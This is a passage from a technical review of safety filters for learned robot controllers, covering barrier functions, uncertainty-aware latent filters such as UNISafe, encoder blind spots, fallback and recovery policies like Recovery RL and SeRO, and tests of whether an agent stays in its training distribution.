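The remaining stalls all came from one starting position, where the unfiltered policy only sometimes grasped the bag safely. Nakamura and colleagues found that the filter occasionally pushed the policy out of its training distribution there, leaving the policy unable to finish the task. So a filter that prevents one kind of failure can cause distribution shift. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates or out-of-distribution detection.

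A camera-only filter can also learn from a filter that has more information. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) uses a photorealistic simulator of the target building, where a teacher filter receives the exact positions of people and obstacles. A student network learns to reproduce the teacher's decisions from images alone. In simulation and real-world tests, the student improved the success rate and collision-free rate of several policies, but the method requires creating the simulator first.

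### From training points to guarantees

Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that their training encourages $B$ to satisfy the barrier conditions only at individual points. $B$ could violate them between those points, so there is no proof that the safe set is invariant or that the filtered robot stays in distribution.

A verification tool can check whole regions instead. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the terms of the barrier condition. If the lower bound is never negative in a region, the condition holds at every state there. The paper reports that this works for much larger networks than earlier tools based on logical solvers could handle. The proof holds only for the equations it starts from, so with a learned dynamics model, it would show that the robot stays off the strip in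 the modeled room, but not necessarily in the real one.

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee from held-out data. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses it to estimate how large a safety margin a learned barrier needs to satisfy its conditions with high probability. The filter, like any limit that changes where the robot goes, may make data collected before it was installed unrepresentative. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses the same problem for policies that engineers update in rounds. It adds an allowance for how much the error can grow between one policy and the next. If the calibrated error limit is 3 centimetres and the new policy can add at most 1, the builder plans for 4. The method assumes that such a maximum increase exists, and the builder has to find it.

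Another option is to keep updating the model of the dynamics while the robot runs. *Neural Barriers* (2026) does this and sets its margin by conformal prediction. In physical experiments with turbulent wind, the controller became less cautious as it gathered data. Its safety guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the dynamics do not change too abruptly from one state to the next.

For filters that use images, a proof about the latent state doesn't automatically cover the real system. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a latent state, so the filter has to make the same decision in both. The paper also cites a 2025 proof that a latent barrier protects the real system if it keeps a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. Setting that margin requires knowing the error everywhere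 the robot might go, including places with no recordings to measure it from.

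## Filtering actions with a world model that knows its uncertainty

A latent safety filter relies on its world model's predictions, so it needs an estimate of how wrong they are. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) estimates this error from disagreement within an ensemble before the robot moves. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) measures it afterwards by comparing each prediction with later sensor readings. Both methods extend a filter that hands control to a backup policy when the requested action could make failure unavoidable.

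### The safety value and the backup policy

The underlying filter comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. The builder chooses a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere. The *safety value* of a state is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if it takes the best available actions:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{t\ge 0}\ell(s_t)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

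Tayal and colleagues' barrier is based on the second form. The living-room robot needs 50 centimetres to stop, and its margin is its distance in metres from the polished strip. At 20 centimetres from the strip, the margin is still positive, but the value is −0.3. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls the states with a negative value the backward reachable set. From these states, failure is inevitable even if it has not happened yet.

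The *backup policy* always takes the action with the highest value. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the requested action leads to. If that state's value is above a small limit $\delta$, the action passes. Otherwise the robot carries out the backup policy's action. Nakamura and colleagues point out that replacing the whole action in this way can disrupt the task. A quadratic program would change the requested action only as much as necessary.

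For a robot that steers by camera, nobody can write down the margin or the dynamics. Engineers therefore train a world model on recorded runs, including some labelled failures, and a classifier that computes the margin from the latent state $z$. They then learn the value and the backup policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each simulated run starts from a recorded state and lasts at most 20 or 30 steps in Seo and colleagues' experiments. With $z'$ as the predicted next state, the update is

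$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes the learning converge, but it also hides distant failures. Suppose the margin is 1 now and will drop permanently to −1 in $n$ steps, whatever the robot does. The formula gives $V=1-2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.85$, the value is positive when the failure is five or more steps away, so the state looks safe. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the value is negative up to about 6,900 steps before the failure. Seo and colleagues raise $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 while training their robot-arm filters.

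Most of these filters fix the failure set during training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify it at run time with an image of what to avoid, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works towards letting the user describe it in language.

### A safe prediction for a dangerous action

Seo and colleagues illustrate the main weakness with a simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle. Its training data contained no run that entered the rectangle. When they simulated such a run in the world model, the car drove in and then suddenly reappeared in a safe place outside.

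The value function learned from these simulations scores driving into the rectangle as safe, so the filter allows it. The backup policy is meant to protect the robot, but it can fail in the same way through model exploitation, because it is trained to choose the action with the highest predicted value.

### UNISafe, step by step

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, starts with a finished world model and trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks beside it. Each network predicts the next latent state, as a bell curve with a mean and a spread, from the current latent state and the action. The score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the average entropy of the single ones:

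$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k}\hat f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H\big(\hat f_k\big).$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two networks predict how far the robot will roll. On the worn carpet, both predict 50 centimetres with a standard deviation of 10. On the polished strip, one predicts 40 and the other 60, each with a standard deviation of 5. The pooled predictions have similar variances, 100 on the carpet and 125 on the strip. With Seo and colleagues' version of entropy, the divergence is 0 on the carpet and 0.68 on the strip, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks. The carpet's random slips therefore don't raise the divergence.

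The networks score the current state together with the action, because the predicted next state can look familiar even when the action is unfamiliar. In the rectangle example, the car's position after the jump is ordinary.

Conformal calibration on held-out familiar runs then sets a threshold $\epsilon$. For the block task described below, Seo and colleagues computed the 95th percentile of the scores in each of 100 runs and set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these values. At least 95% of new familiar runs should have no more than 5% of their steps above the threshold. Using each run's highest score would have given fewer false alarms, but they found that it let too many unfamiliar steps through.

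The next step adds the score to the state and changes the margin to

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\},\qquad \kappa>0.$$

Crossing the threshold now counts as a failure, as hitting an obstacle does. With $\epsilon=0.3$ and $\kappa=1$, a move on the strip with a score of 0.68 has a margin of at most −0.38, however safe its predicted outcome looks. Seo and colleagues then rerun the reachability analysis with the new margin. If every action on the strip is unfamiliar, the value is negative as soon as the robot arrives there, so the filter also rejects the familiar left turn that leads to the strip.

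The filter overrides an action if the action scores above $\epsilon$ or the resulting state's value is at or below $\delta$. If even the backup policy's action scores above $\epsilon$, an extended version stops the robot and asks for human help.

### Tests with a car, three blocks and a Jenga tower

In a first test, the simulated car had to stay out of two regions that none of its 1,000 training runs had entered. With UNISafe's score, 97% of its runs stayed safe, compared with 94% using the plain variance of the networks' average predictions and 64% using only the density of the latent state. The density-based filter also rated 44% of unsafe states as safe, which supports scoring actions as well as states. The threshold also had a large effect. At its calibrated value, the filter rated 5% of unsafe states as safe, but raising it by 0.3 increased this to 56%.

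A second test used a round obstacle, 1,000 expert runs that avoided it and 50 random runs. UNISafe rated 5% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 30% for the filter without the uncertainty term. UNISafe also kept the car safe 82% of the time from 181 difficult starting positions, compared with 63% without the term. Its advantage disappeared once the data included 500 random runs, because the world model had enough examples of failure to learn from. Seo and colleagues also used the car's true position, which a real robot would not know, to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the marked area, where driving is unfamiliar but harmless.

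The main simulation used a Franka robot arm, which had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions. A run times out if it neither succeeds nor fails.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Timed out | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL penalty, recorded data only | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
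| CQL penalty, with simulated data | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Reachability without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with latent density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the actions to do so. Using ensemble variance instead of the divergence led to slightly fewer failures but many more timeouts. The arm therefore finishes its task more often with the divergence, as expected of a score that ignores random noise.

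The filter also worked with policies it had not been built for. A policy that imitated 200 safe runs failed 44% of the time alone, 51% with the reachability filter that lacked an uncertainty term, and 15% with UNISafe. A filter with a bad world model can therefore be worse than no filter. Seo and colleagues also tested a policy trained in a latent world model with a penalty on uncertainty, much like MOPO's. In this test, the soft penalty during training was a poor substitute for a filter. The policy failed in 63% of runs alone and in 26% with UNISafe, though a third of the filtered runs timed out.

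A real Franka arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with the filter that had no uncertainty term, while UNISafe intervened more than twice as often. Because every sequence had originally ended in a collapse, this test doesn't measure how often the filter would spoil a good attempt. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover that either, because it applies only to the uncertainty score, not the whole filter.

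### Low disagreement, large error

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement reflects the error of a whole simulated run. They used Dreamer, the same family of world models as UNISafe, on four simulated control tasks. When runs started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to ordinary levels, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Plots of the latent states show the simulated runs drifting back to regions that the training data covered well, which may explain why disagreement fell. The model also overestimated the rewards during these runs.

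UNISafe has some protection against this because its safety value depends on the worst moment of a run. A single step above the threshold makes the run a failure, even if every later score is low. But if small errors build up without any step crossing the threshold, the value can stay high while the simulation moves further from reality.

### Measuring the error as the robot moves

Cao and Bansal leave the world model and the safety value as they are and add an error check while the robot is running. At each step:

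1. The encoder computes the latent state $z_t$ from the new observation, and the filter measures its distance from the state $\hat z_t$ that the world model had predicted, $e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$.
2. Adaptive conformal inference turns the errors so far into a radius $q$, which grows after large errors and shrinks after small ones.
3. The world model predicts the next state $\hat z_{t+1}$ for the requested action. All latent states within $q$ of this prediction count as plausible outcomes.
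4. A gradient-based search looks for the lowest safety value among them,

$$\bar V=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z),$$

and the backup policy takes over if $\bar V\le\delta$.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and $\delta=0.15$. The action passes with a radius of 0.5, because the lowest value is 0.4, but the filter intervenes with a radius of 2, because the lowest value is then 0.1.

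Calibration runs set a maximum radius, because a very large radius would include latent states that don't correspond to anything real. The filter starts at this maximum and becomes less strict as evidence comes in.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the true error exceeds the radius, but it is loose for short runs. With the settings from their simulated arm, there is a 95% chance that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction $0.3+17/T$ of the steps in a run of $T$ steps, which is 47% for 100 steps. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. Even a correct radius helps only if the safety value is accurate for the states inside it.

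Cao and Bansal's first experiment resembles the case of the floor waxed overnight. A simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and a map of the scores showed no difference between the zone and its surroundings. ACoFi, another filter from 2026, adjusts its limit when the safety value is inconsistent with its training target. It also failed to react, because the value and the target came from the same wrong model. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

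They then had a simulated Franka arm place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. When they delayed the camera images or changed the world model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while their filter succeeded most often.

Finally, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal tested four filters under three conditions, replaying 20 failed and 20 successful attempts for each filter in each condition, for a total of 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both their filter and UNISafe rescued many of the failed attempts. When images were delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many as Cao and Bansal's. UNISafe's score stayed low, probably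 because the delayed images were still familiar.

### Should an unfamiliar state count as a failure?

Cao and Bansal object to UNISafe's central step of treating ensemble disagreement as failure. In a complex task, the ensemble's predictions often disagree, so the filter keeps switching to the backup policy. In their simulation, this repeatedly left the arm in unfamiliar states from which it could not recover. Their own filter allows unfamiliar states and becomes more conservative only to the extent that the world model's predictions are wrong there.

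That is a good argument if the aim is to finish a task without accidents, but a weaker one if the aim is to keep the agent near its training data, because their filter doesn't try to do that. The comparison that showed the stalling was also run by the developers of a rival method, although UNISafe's 28% timeout rate with the imitation policy also suggests stalling.

The living-room robot shows how the two differ in practice.

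| | UNISafe | Cao and Bansal's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Additional parts | An ensemble and a retrained safety value | A search at every step, with the existing safety value |
| Earliest reaction | Before an unfamiliar action | After a wrong prediction |
| Harmless new rug | Avoids it if the ensemble disagrees | Crosses it if predictions stay accurate |
| Floor waxed overnight | Probably misses the change | Reacts after the first slide |
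| Top of an unfamiliar staircase | Can stop before the first step | May react too late |

With its search, Cao and Bansal's filter needed about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe, but this was still fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second. A builder could use both checks, relying on disagreement for the first unfamiliar action and on measured error for changes in familiar places.

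### Scenes that the encoder cannot tell apart

Both filters receive observations only through the encoder. In the Jenga task, this worked well for some changes. When the target block had a new colour, disagreement stayed low and UNISafe still corrected a dangerous push. When the images differed greatly from the training data, disagreement exceeded the threshold even for the backup policy's action, and the robot stopped.

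A new scene is dangerous when the encoder maps it to a familiar latent state. Suppose someone has fitted a glass door in a doorway, and the encoder gives it the same latent state as the open doorway. UNISafe's networks receive a familiar state and a familiar action, so their predictions agree. Cao and Bansal's filter predicts the latent state of an open doorway, and the encoder reports that state, so the error is small and the radius shrinks. The filter becomes less cautious as the robot approaches the glass, and the error rises only when the robot hits the door and stops.

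Some dangers never produce a prediction error. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove this with a system that has one visible and one hidden variable. In a simple version, the visible variable $x_1$ changes only with the action, the hidden one grows as $\dot x_2=x_2$, and the system is safe while $1-x_1-x_2/2\ge 0$. Without any action, a run that starts at $x_1=x_2=0$ stays safe forever, but one that starts at $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0.1$ becomes unsafe after about three seconds. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs and every prediction is exact, so a monitor that uses only latent states and actions cannot distinguish them.

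They found the same problem in a simulated cart that balances a pole, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's motion. Two runs had identical latent states and prediction errors, yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9. The problem is less severe if the hidden variable stabilizes on its own. A filter can then stay safe by adding a margin equal to the most that safety can vary between states that share a latent state.

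Learned encoders can discard information about visible dangers too. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a planner pushed a ball through a maze containing a block. The filter was tested on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder left it out almost completely. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, accepting the push in 116 pairs and refusing it in 484. Calibration had limited the filter to accepting about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but it accepted 15% of those where the block caused the danger.

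Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. The filter then distinguished 10% of the pairs, compared with 86% when it used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. With the separate encoder, the planner reached 72% of its goals, the same as without a filter, but it reached 39% when the filter used the world model's latent state. These results come from one maze and one world model. Unlike Dreamer, that model did not have to reconstruct its camera images, so Dreamer's encoder might have kept more information about the block.

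A separate encoder can recover what the first one dropped, but not what the camera never recorded, such as fresh wax that leaves the floor looking the same. It also learns to keep what affected safety in its training data. That data included the blocks in the maze but would not include a glass door in the living room, so the second encoder might drop the door too. A detector that checks the camera image itself for unfamiliar content doesn't depend on either encoder, but it has the weaknesses of image density described earlier.

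## What to do when no familiar action is left

The methods described so far assume that the agent starts in a familiar state and that at least one familiar action exists. If a child puts the living-room robot down in the kitchen, both assumptions fail, but the software still has to send a command to the motors. Passing on the policy's original action, as some of the learned filters did, offers no protection.

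Taking the policy's second choice is unlikely to help much either. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined agents that follow written directions through buildings. Of the decisions that risked a collision, only 0.4% to 4.0% had a safe alternative that the policy scored within 10 points of its first choice. The policies' outputs predicted collisions poorly, with AUCs between 0.30 and 0.67, whereas depth measurements reached 0.76 to 0.83 on one benchmark. These results suggest that a fallback needs information from outside the policy, though they concern collisions rather than unfamiliar states.

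### When stopping is dangerous

According to *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform*, a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar input can return control to the driver or stop as soon as practically possible. Both take time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop, and it may stop in a motorway lane. If the driver needs 4 seconds to take over, the policy that has just become unreliable steers the car for another 120 metres.

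A drone with rotors can hover if it still knows its position and has enough charge. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) describes one that may stop when only narrow gaps remain and turn on the spot until it finds a safe direction. A fixed-wing aeroplane can't stop in the air because it needs forward speed to stay up. The living-room robot can't always stop either, since locking its wheels on the polished strip may just make it slide.

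A fallback therefore has to start while it can still work. Driving more slowly leaves more time to start it. At 15 metres per second, the same car stops in 2.5 seconds and 19 metres.

### Handing over to a simple controller

If the agent has to keep moving, a simpler controller can take over. *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early version for a robot that steered by camera. A neural network guided the robot while an autoencoder compressed and then rebuilt each camera image. If the rebuilt image differed greatly from the original, the system treated the image as novel, and the robot reverted to a cautious behaviour that did not depend on the network's training.

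In familiar surroundings, the network drove 50% faster than the cautious baseline. At 0.6 metres per second, the baseline would take 10 seconds to cross a six-metre room, and the network would take 6.7. If false alarms forced the robot to drive cautiously for a fifth of the way, the crossing would take 7.3 seconds. False alarms add so little time that the builder can set a strict limit, which would be a poor choice if every alarm stopped the robot.

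The cautious controller also lets the robot keep collecting data, unlike a planner that freezes when its uncertainty is high. Richter's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, reports that a system with automatic labelling can start with no training and gradually become familiar with more types of surroundings.

The handover requires a fallback controller that is safe without the learned parts and an alarm that goes off when needed. If the autoencoder accurately reconstructs the image of a glass door, the alarm does not go off and the fast network stays in control.

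Some newer systems correct the learned policy's route instead of replacing the policy. In *CARE*, Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025) add a module that pushes planned paths away from obstacles, without retraining the policy or adding range sensors. They report 100% fewer collisions in the best case of their real-world tests. *DevGRU* (2026) estimates the probability of a collision from a depth image and corrects the robot's next subgoals when that probability is high. Both can keep a robot from hitting furniture in an unfamiliar room, but neither is designed to return it to a familiar one.

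### A trained recovery policy

When nobody can write a safe controller by hand, the builder can train one. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use two policies. The task policy pursues reward, and the recovery policy tries to avoid breaking a constraint. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\,c_{t'}\Big],$$

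where $c_{t'}$ is 1 if the state at step $t'$ breaks the constraint, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. If the task policy's action scores above a limit $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the recovery policy acts instead. It learns to choose actions with a low $Q_{\text{risk}}$.

The task policy keeps learning while the recovery policy intervenes. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the result alongside the action the task policy proposed, rather than the one the robot carried out. The task policy can then learn that proposing a dangerous action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed its task.

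The critic needs examples of violations before the robot starts. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected them by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. The table shows how many examples they used, and how often the recovery policy was already in control when a later violation occurred. It has separate results for the version of the recovery policy that acts directly and the version that plans with a learned dynamics model.

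| Task | Violating states in the initial data | Recovery already active, direct | Recovery already active, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 3,466 of 20,000 | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block out of a group | 363 of 20,000 | 95% | 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 896 of 20,000 | 55% | 27% |
| Physical surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 649 of 6,000 | 0% | not tested |

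In simulation, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On the surgical robot, where each method had three runs, it achieved about 3 times as many. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise successes per violation.

The remaining violations had different causes. In the block-lifting task, the critic nearly always detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation. On the physical robot, the critic missed every violation, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

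Recovery RL also deals with danger rather than unfamiliarity. Kim and colleagues point out in the SeRO paper that Recovery RL returns the agent from states that were part of its training environment. In the kitchen, the critic's estimate may be as unreliable as the policy's actions.

### Training a policy to return to the data

A policy trained from a fixed dataset never learns what to do outside it. State deviation correction (SDC), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds random noise to recorded states and trains the policy to choose actions that lead from the altered states back towards the data. Because the noise creates the practice cases, SDC needs no recordings of failures.

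Returning to any recorded state may not be enough, because some of those states may be bad ones. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, therefore favour states from which the agent can expect a high return. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, their method, SCAS, adds noise to $s$ to make $\hat s$. It then trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise the average of

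$$(1-\lambda)\,Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)-\lambda\,e^{\alpha[V(s')-V(s)]}\,\big\lVert M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $Q$ and $V$ are estimated returns, and $M$ is a learned dynamics model. The first term rewards good actions in recorded states. The second penalises the distance between the state the policy's action leads to from the altered state and the state where the recorded step ended. The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign before the second term, so training on it as printed would push the agent away from the data.

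Suppose a recorded move took the living-room robot from 10 centimetres off the centre line to 8, and noise shifts the starting point to 13. Repeating the driver's action would leave the robot at 11, so the policy learns to steer harder and end nearer 8. With $\alpha=2$, a recorded move has a weight of 2.7 if it raised the expected return by 0.5, and 0.37 if it lowered the return by the same amount.

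The table gives average scores on D4RL. IQL is a method that learns only from recorded actions.

| Method | Running and hopping, 12 datasets | Ant in a maze, 6 datasets | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 59.1 | 36.3 | 250 |
| IQL | 59.9 | 65.4 | 100 |
| SDC | 59.6 | 48.2 | 420 |
| SCAS | 67.5 | 68.5 | 140 |

SCAS used the same settings for every dataset, whereas *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises SDC for adding a weight that makes an already complex system hard to tune. But nearly 90% of SCAS's lead over SDC in the first column comes from the four Hopper datasets, and the two methods scored almost the same on the Walker2d datasets.

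These scores come from ordinary test runs, so they are only indirect evidence of recovery. Mao and colleagues tested recovery more directly by adding random noise to the agent's actions for varying numbers of steps. SCAS scored higher than SDC, CQL and another offline method at every noise level, and its performance fell less as the noise increased.

Noisy actions usually move an agent only a little way from its data, as does the noise added in training. A robot lying on its side is much further from the data. The dynamics model is another limit, because SCAS relies on its predictions at the states altered by this noise, which are outside the model's training data. I expect the method to correct small deviations, but I would not rely on it for large ones.

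### Retraining after the event

SeRO is meant for agents that have already left their training distribution. Kim and colleagues first measured how badly ordinary policies perform in that situation. They trained policies to move four simulated bodies forward, ending each run if the body fell or turned over. Then they tested the same policies with the bodies starting in poses that training had excluded.

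| Body | Average return in training conditions | Unseen starting pose | Average return from that pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 11,896 | Upside down | −635 |
| Hopper | 3,411 | Lying face up | 758 |
| Walker2d | 4,070 | Lying face down | 576 |
| Ant | 5,555 | Upside down | 1 |

SeRO then lets the agent practise from the new pose. Nobody has to write a reward for getting up, because the agent earns more as its state becomes more familiar. The method measures the Monte Carlo dropout variance of each output from part of the original policy. Dividing by the largest variance seen for that output gives values $x_i$ between 0 and 1, which SeRO combines into an *uncertainty distance*:

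$$d=\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i x_i}.$$

This average gives large values more weight. If two outputs have values of 0.9 and 0.1, their ordinary mean is 0.5, but $d$ is 0.82, so a familiar-looking output does little to offset an unfamiliar one. While the agent is outside the training distribution, its reward is $-\lambda d$, with $d$ computed for the next state. Once the agent is back inside, the reward returns to the ordinary task reward.

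While learning to get up, the agent could forget how to walk. SeRO therefore adds a penalty for acting differently from the original policy $\pi_{\text{org}}$:

$$(1-d)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{org}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

In a familiar state with $d=0.1$, this penalty has a weight of 0.9, which preserves the old behaviour. When the agent is on its back and $d=0.9$, the penalty's weight is only 0.1, so the agent can try something new.

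With SeRO, agents with all four bodies learned to get up and returned to about their training performance. Two simpler forms of retraining did worse. Agents that kept receiving the task reward in unfamiliar states failed with every body, and the ant learned to move without righting itself. Agents that received no reward until they reached a familiar state did not regain their original performance, and the HalfCheetah never got back on its feet. The simulator determined which states were familiar in these comparisons, but SeRO did about as well when it used a limit on $d$ instead.

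The main drawback is that the agent learns by acting outside its training distribution, where its actions are least reliable. The HalfCheetah shook its legs and hit the floor to tumble over, and the ant struck the floor with its legs to gain momentum. A physical robot could break something by moving this way. Kim and colleagues also considered only poses from which the body can physically recover. The reward relies on dropout, which can underestimate uncertainty, so the agent might settle in an unfamiliar state that scores as familiar.

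### Asking a person

A person can often handle a situation that no training data covered, and the extended version of UNISafe can already call for human help. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that their critic could be used to call a human supervisor when a recovery policy is too hard to learn, since in most tasks it raised an alarm before a violation. This would not have worked for their surgical robot, because the critic never raised an alarm before a violation in that task.

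The alarm may also come too late. With the settings Thananjeyan and colleagues used for one navigation task, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}=0.3$, an accurate critic detects an inevitable violation five steps ahead, because $0.8^5$ (0.33) is above the threshold and $0.8^6$ (0.26) is below it. With their maze settings, 0.5 and 0.15, it detects one only two steps ahead. The living-room robot takes half a second per step, so its owner would have between 1 and 2.5 seconds to respond. Thananjeyan and colleagues count late alarms as failures of the recovery policy, so the high percentages in the table don't show that a person could have helped in time.

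Unless someone is watching continuously, the agent needs a safe way to wait for an operator. False alarms also add to operators' workload. If 200 robots each make 20 crossings a day and 5% of crossings raise a false alarm, operators receive 200 unnecessary calls a day, which take 10 hours at three minutes each. Each genuine call can add a recorded recovery to the training data.

### Choosing a fallback

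The builder has to choose before the agent runs, because most of these options need preparation. The choice depends mainly on whether the agent can wait safely:

1. If the agent can stop and wait safely, it should do so and call a person. This suits the living-room robot on carpet.
2. If it can't stop safely where it is, a simple controller should take it to a place where it can. The controller must work without the learned parts that have become unreliable, and the alarm must leave it enough time.
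3. If nobody can write such a controller, but the builder can collect examples of failure safely, a trained recovery policy is the next choice. It needs testing in the situations where it will have to take over.
4. If the policy learns from a fixed dataset, training it to correct small deviations is a useful addition to any of these fallbacks, but not a replacement for them.
5. Retraining is suitable only where failed attempts do no harm, preferably in a simulator that reproduces the new situation. A car in traffic or a drone in flight should never start learning this way.

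If none of the first three options is available, the agent should operate only at speeds and in places where stopping is safe.

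## Testing a claim that an agent stays in distribution

An evaluator often starts with a claim such as "the robot stays in distribution". No test can confirm or refute it until it names the training data, the score, the limit, the conditions and a rate. For the living-room robot, a testable version is that at most 1% of crossings in furnished living rooms include a step above the limit. The evaluator can then work through these tests:

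1. Score the visited states with a detector that the method didn't use. This rules out a log that looks clean only because the method's own score is wrong.
2. Try that detector on ordinary runs and on runs that are certainly unfamiliar. This rules out a detector that reacts to the wrong thing or to nothing.
3. Vary the limit and compare methods that intervene equally often. This rules out a method that works only because the robot does less.
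4. Complete enough runs for the claimed rate. This rules out luck.
5. Change the surroundings and the sensors. This rules out a result that holds only in undisturbed conditions.
6. Examine what the robot does in familiar states. This rules out behaviour that is familiar but harmful.

### A second measure of familiarity

Counts of collisions or falls are an unreliable test of whether an agent stays in distribution, though developers often use them because these events are easy to see. A robot can cross the polished strip without hitting anything, and it can bump into a table leg in the most familiar part of the room.

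High reward is an even weaker sign that an agent stays in distribution. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) introduces an offline method, OFQL, and infers from its higher average return that it handles unfamiliar states better than an earlier method, DQL. But OFQL could also have earned more by acting better in familiar states. The paper also compares each method's actions with an expert's in states the expert visited. OFQL's mean squared difference from the expert was 0.458 on one dataset and 0.560 on another, against 0.462 and 0.582 for DQL. These gaps are small, and even a large one would only show how well a policy acts in those states. To test the claim, an evaluator needs to know how often the policy enters them.

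The second detector should use a different kind of score and, if possible, different inputs. If the planner used ensemble disagreement in a latent state, the evaluator could measure the distance to the nearest recorded moves, using positions from a ceiling camera. The developer should also hold back some of the driver's crossings for comparison. If the detector raises an alarm in 4% of those crossings and 5% of the robot's, the robot stays about as close to the data as the driver did. If it raises an alarm in 30% of the robot's crossings, the claim is doubtful, even if the method's own log shows the robot staying in distribution.

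### Checking the detector

A detector's score can change during a run even if nothing unusual happens. Suppose the score rises from 1 near the first door to 2 near the far door, where the driver recorded fewer moves. If a tester moves a chair halfway through the crossing and compares the scores before and after, the rise will look like a response to the chair, even if moving the chair had no effect on the score.

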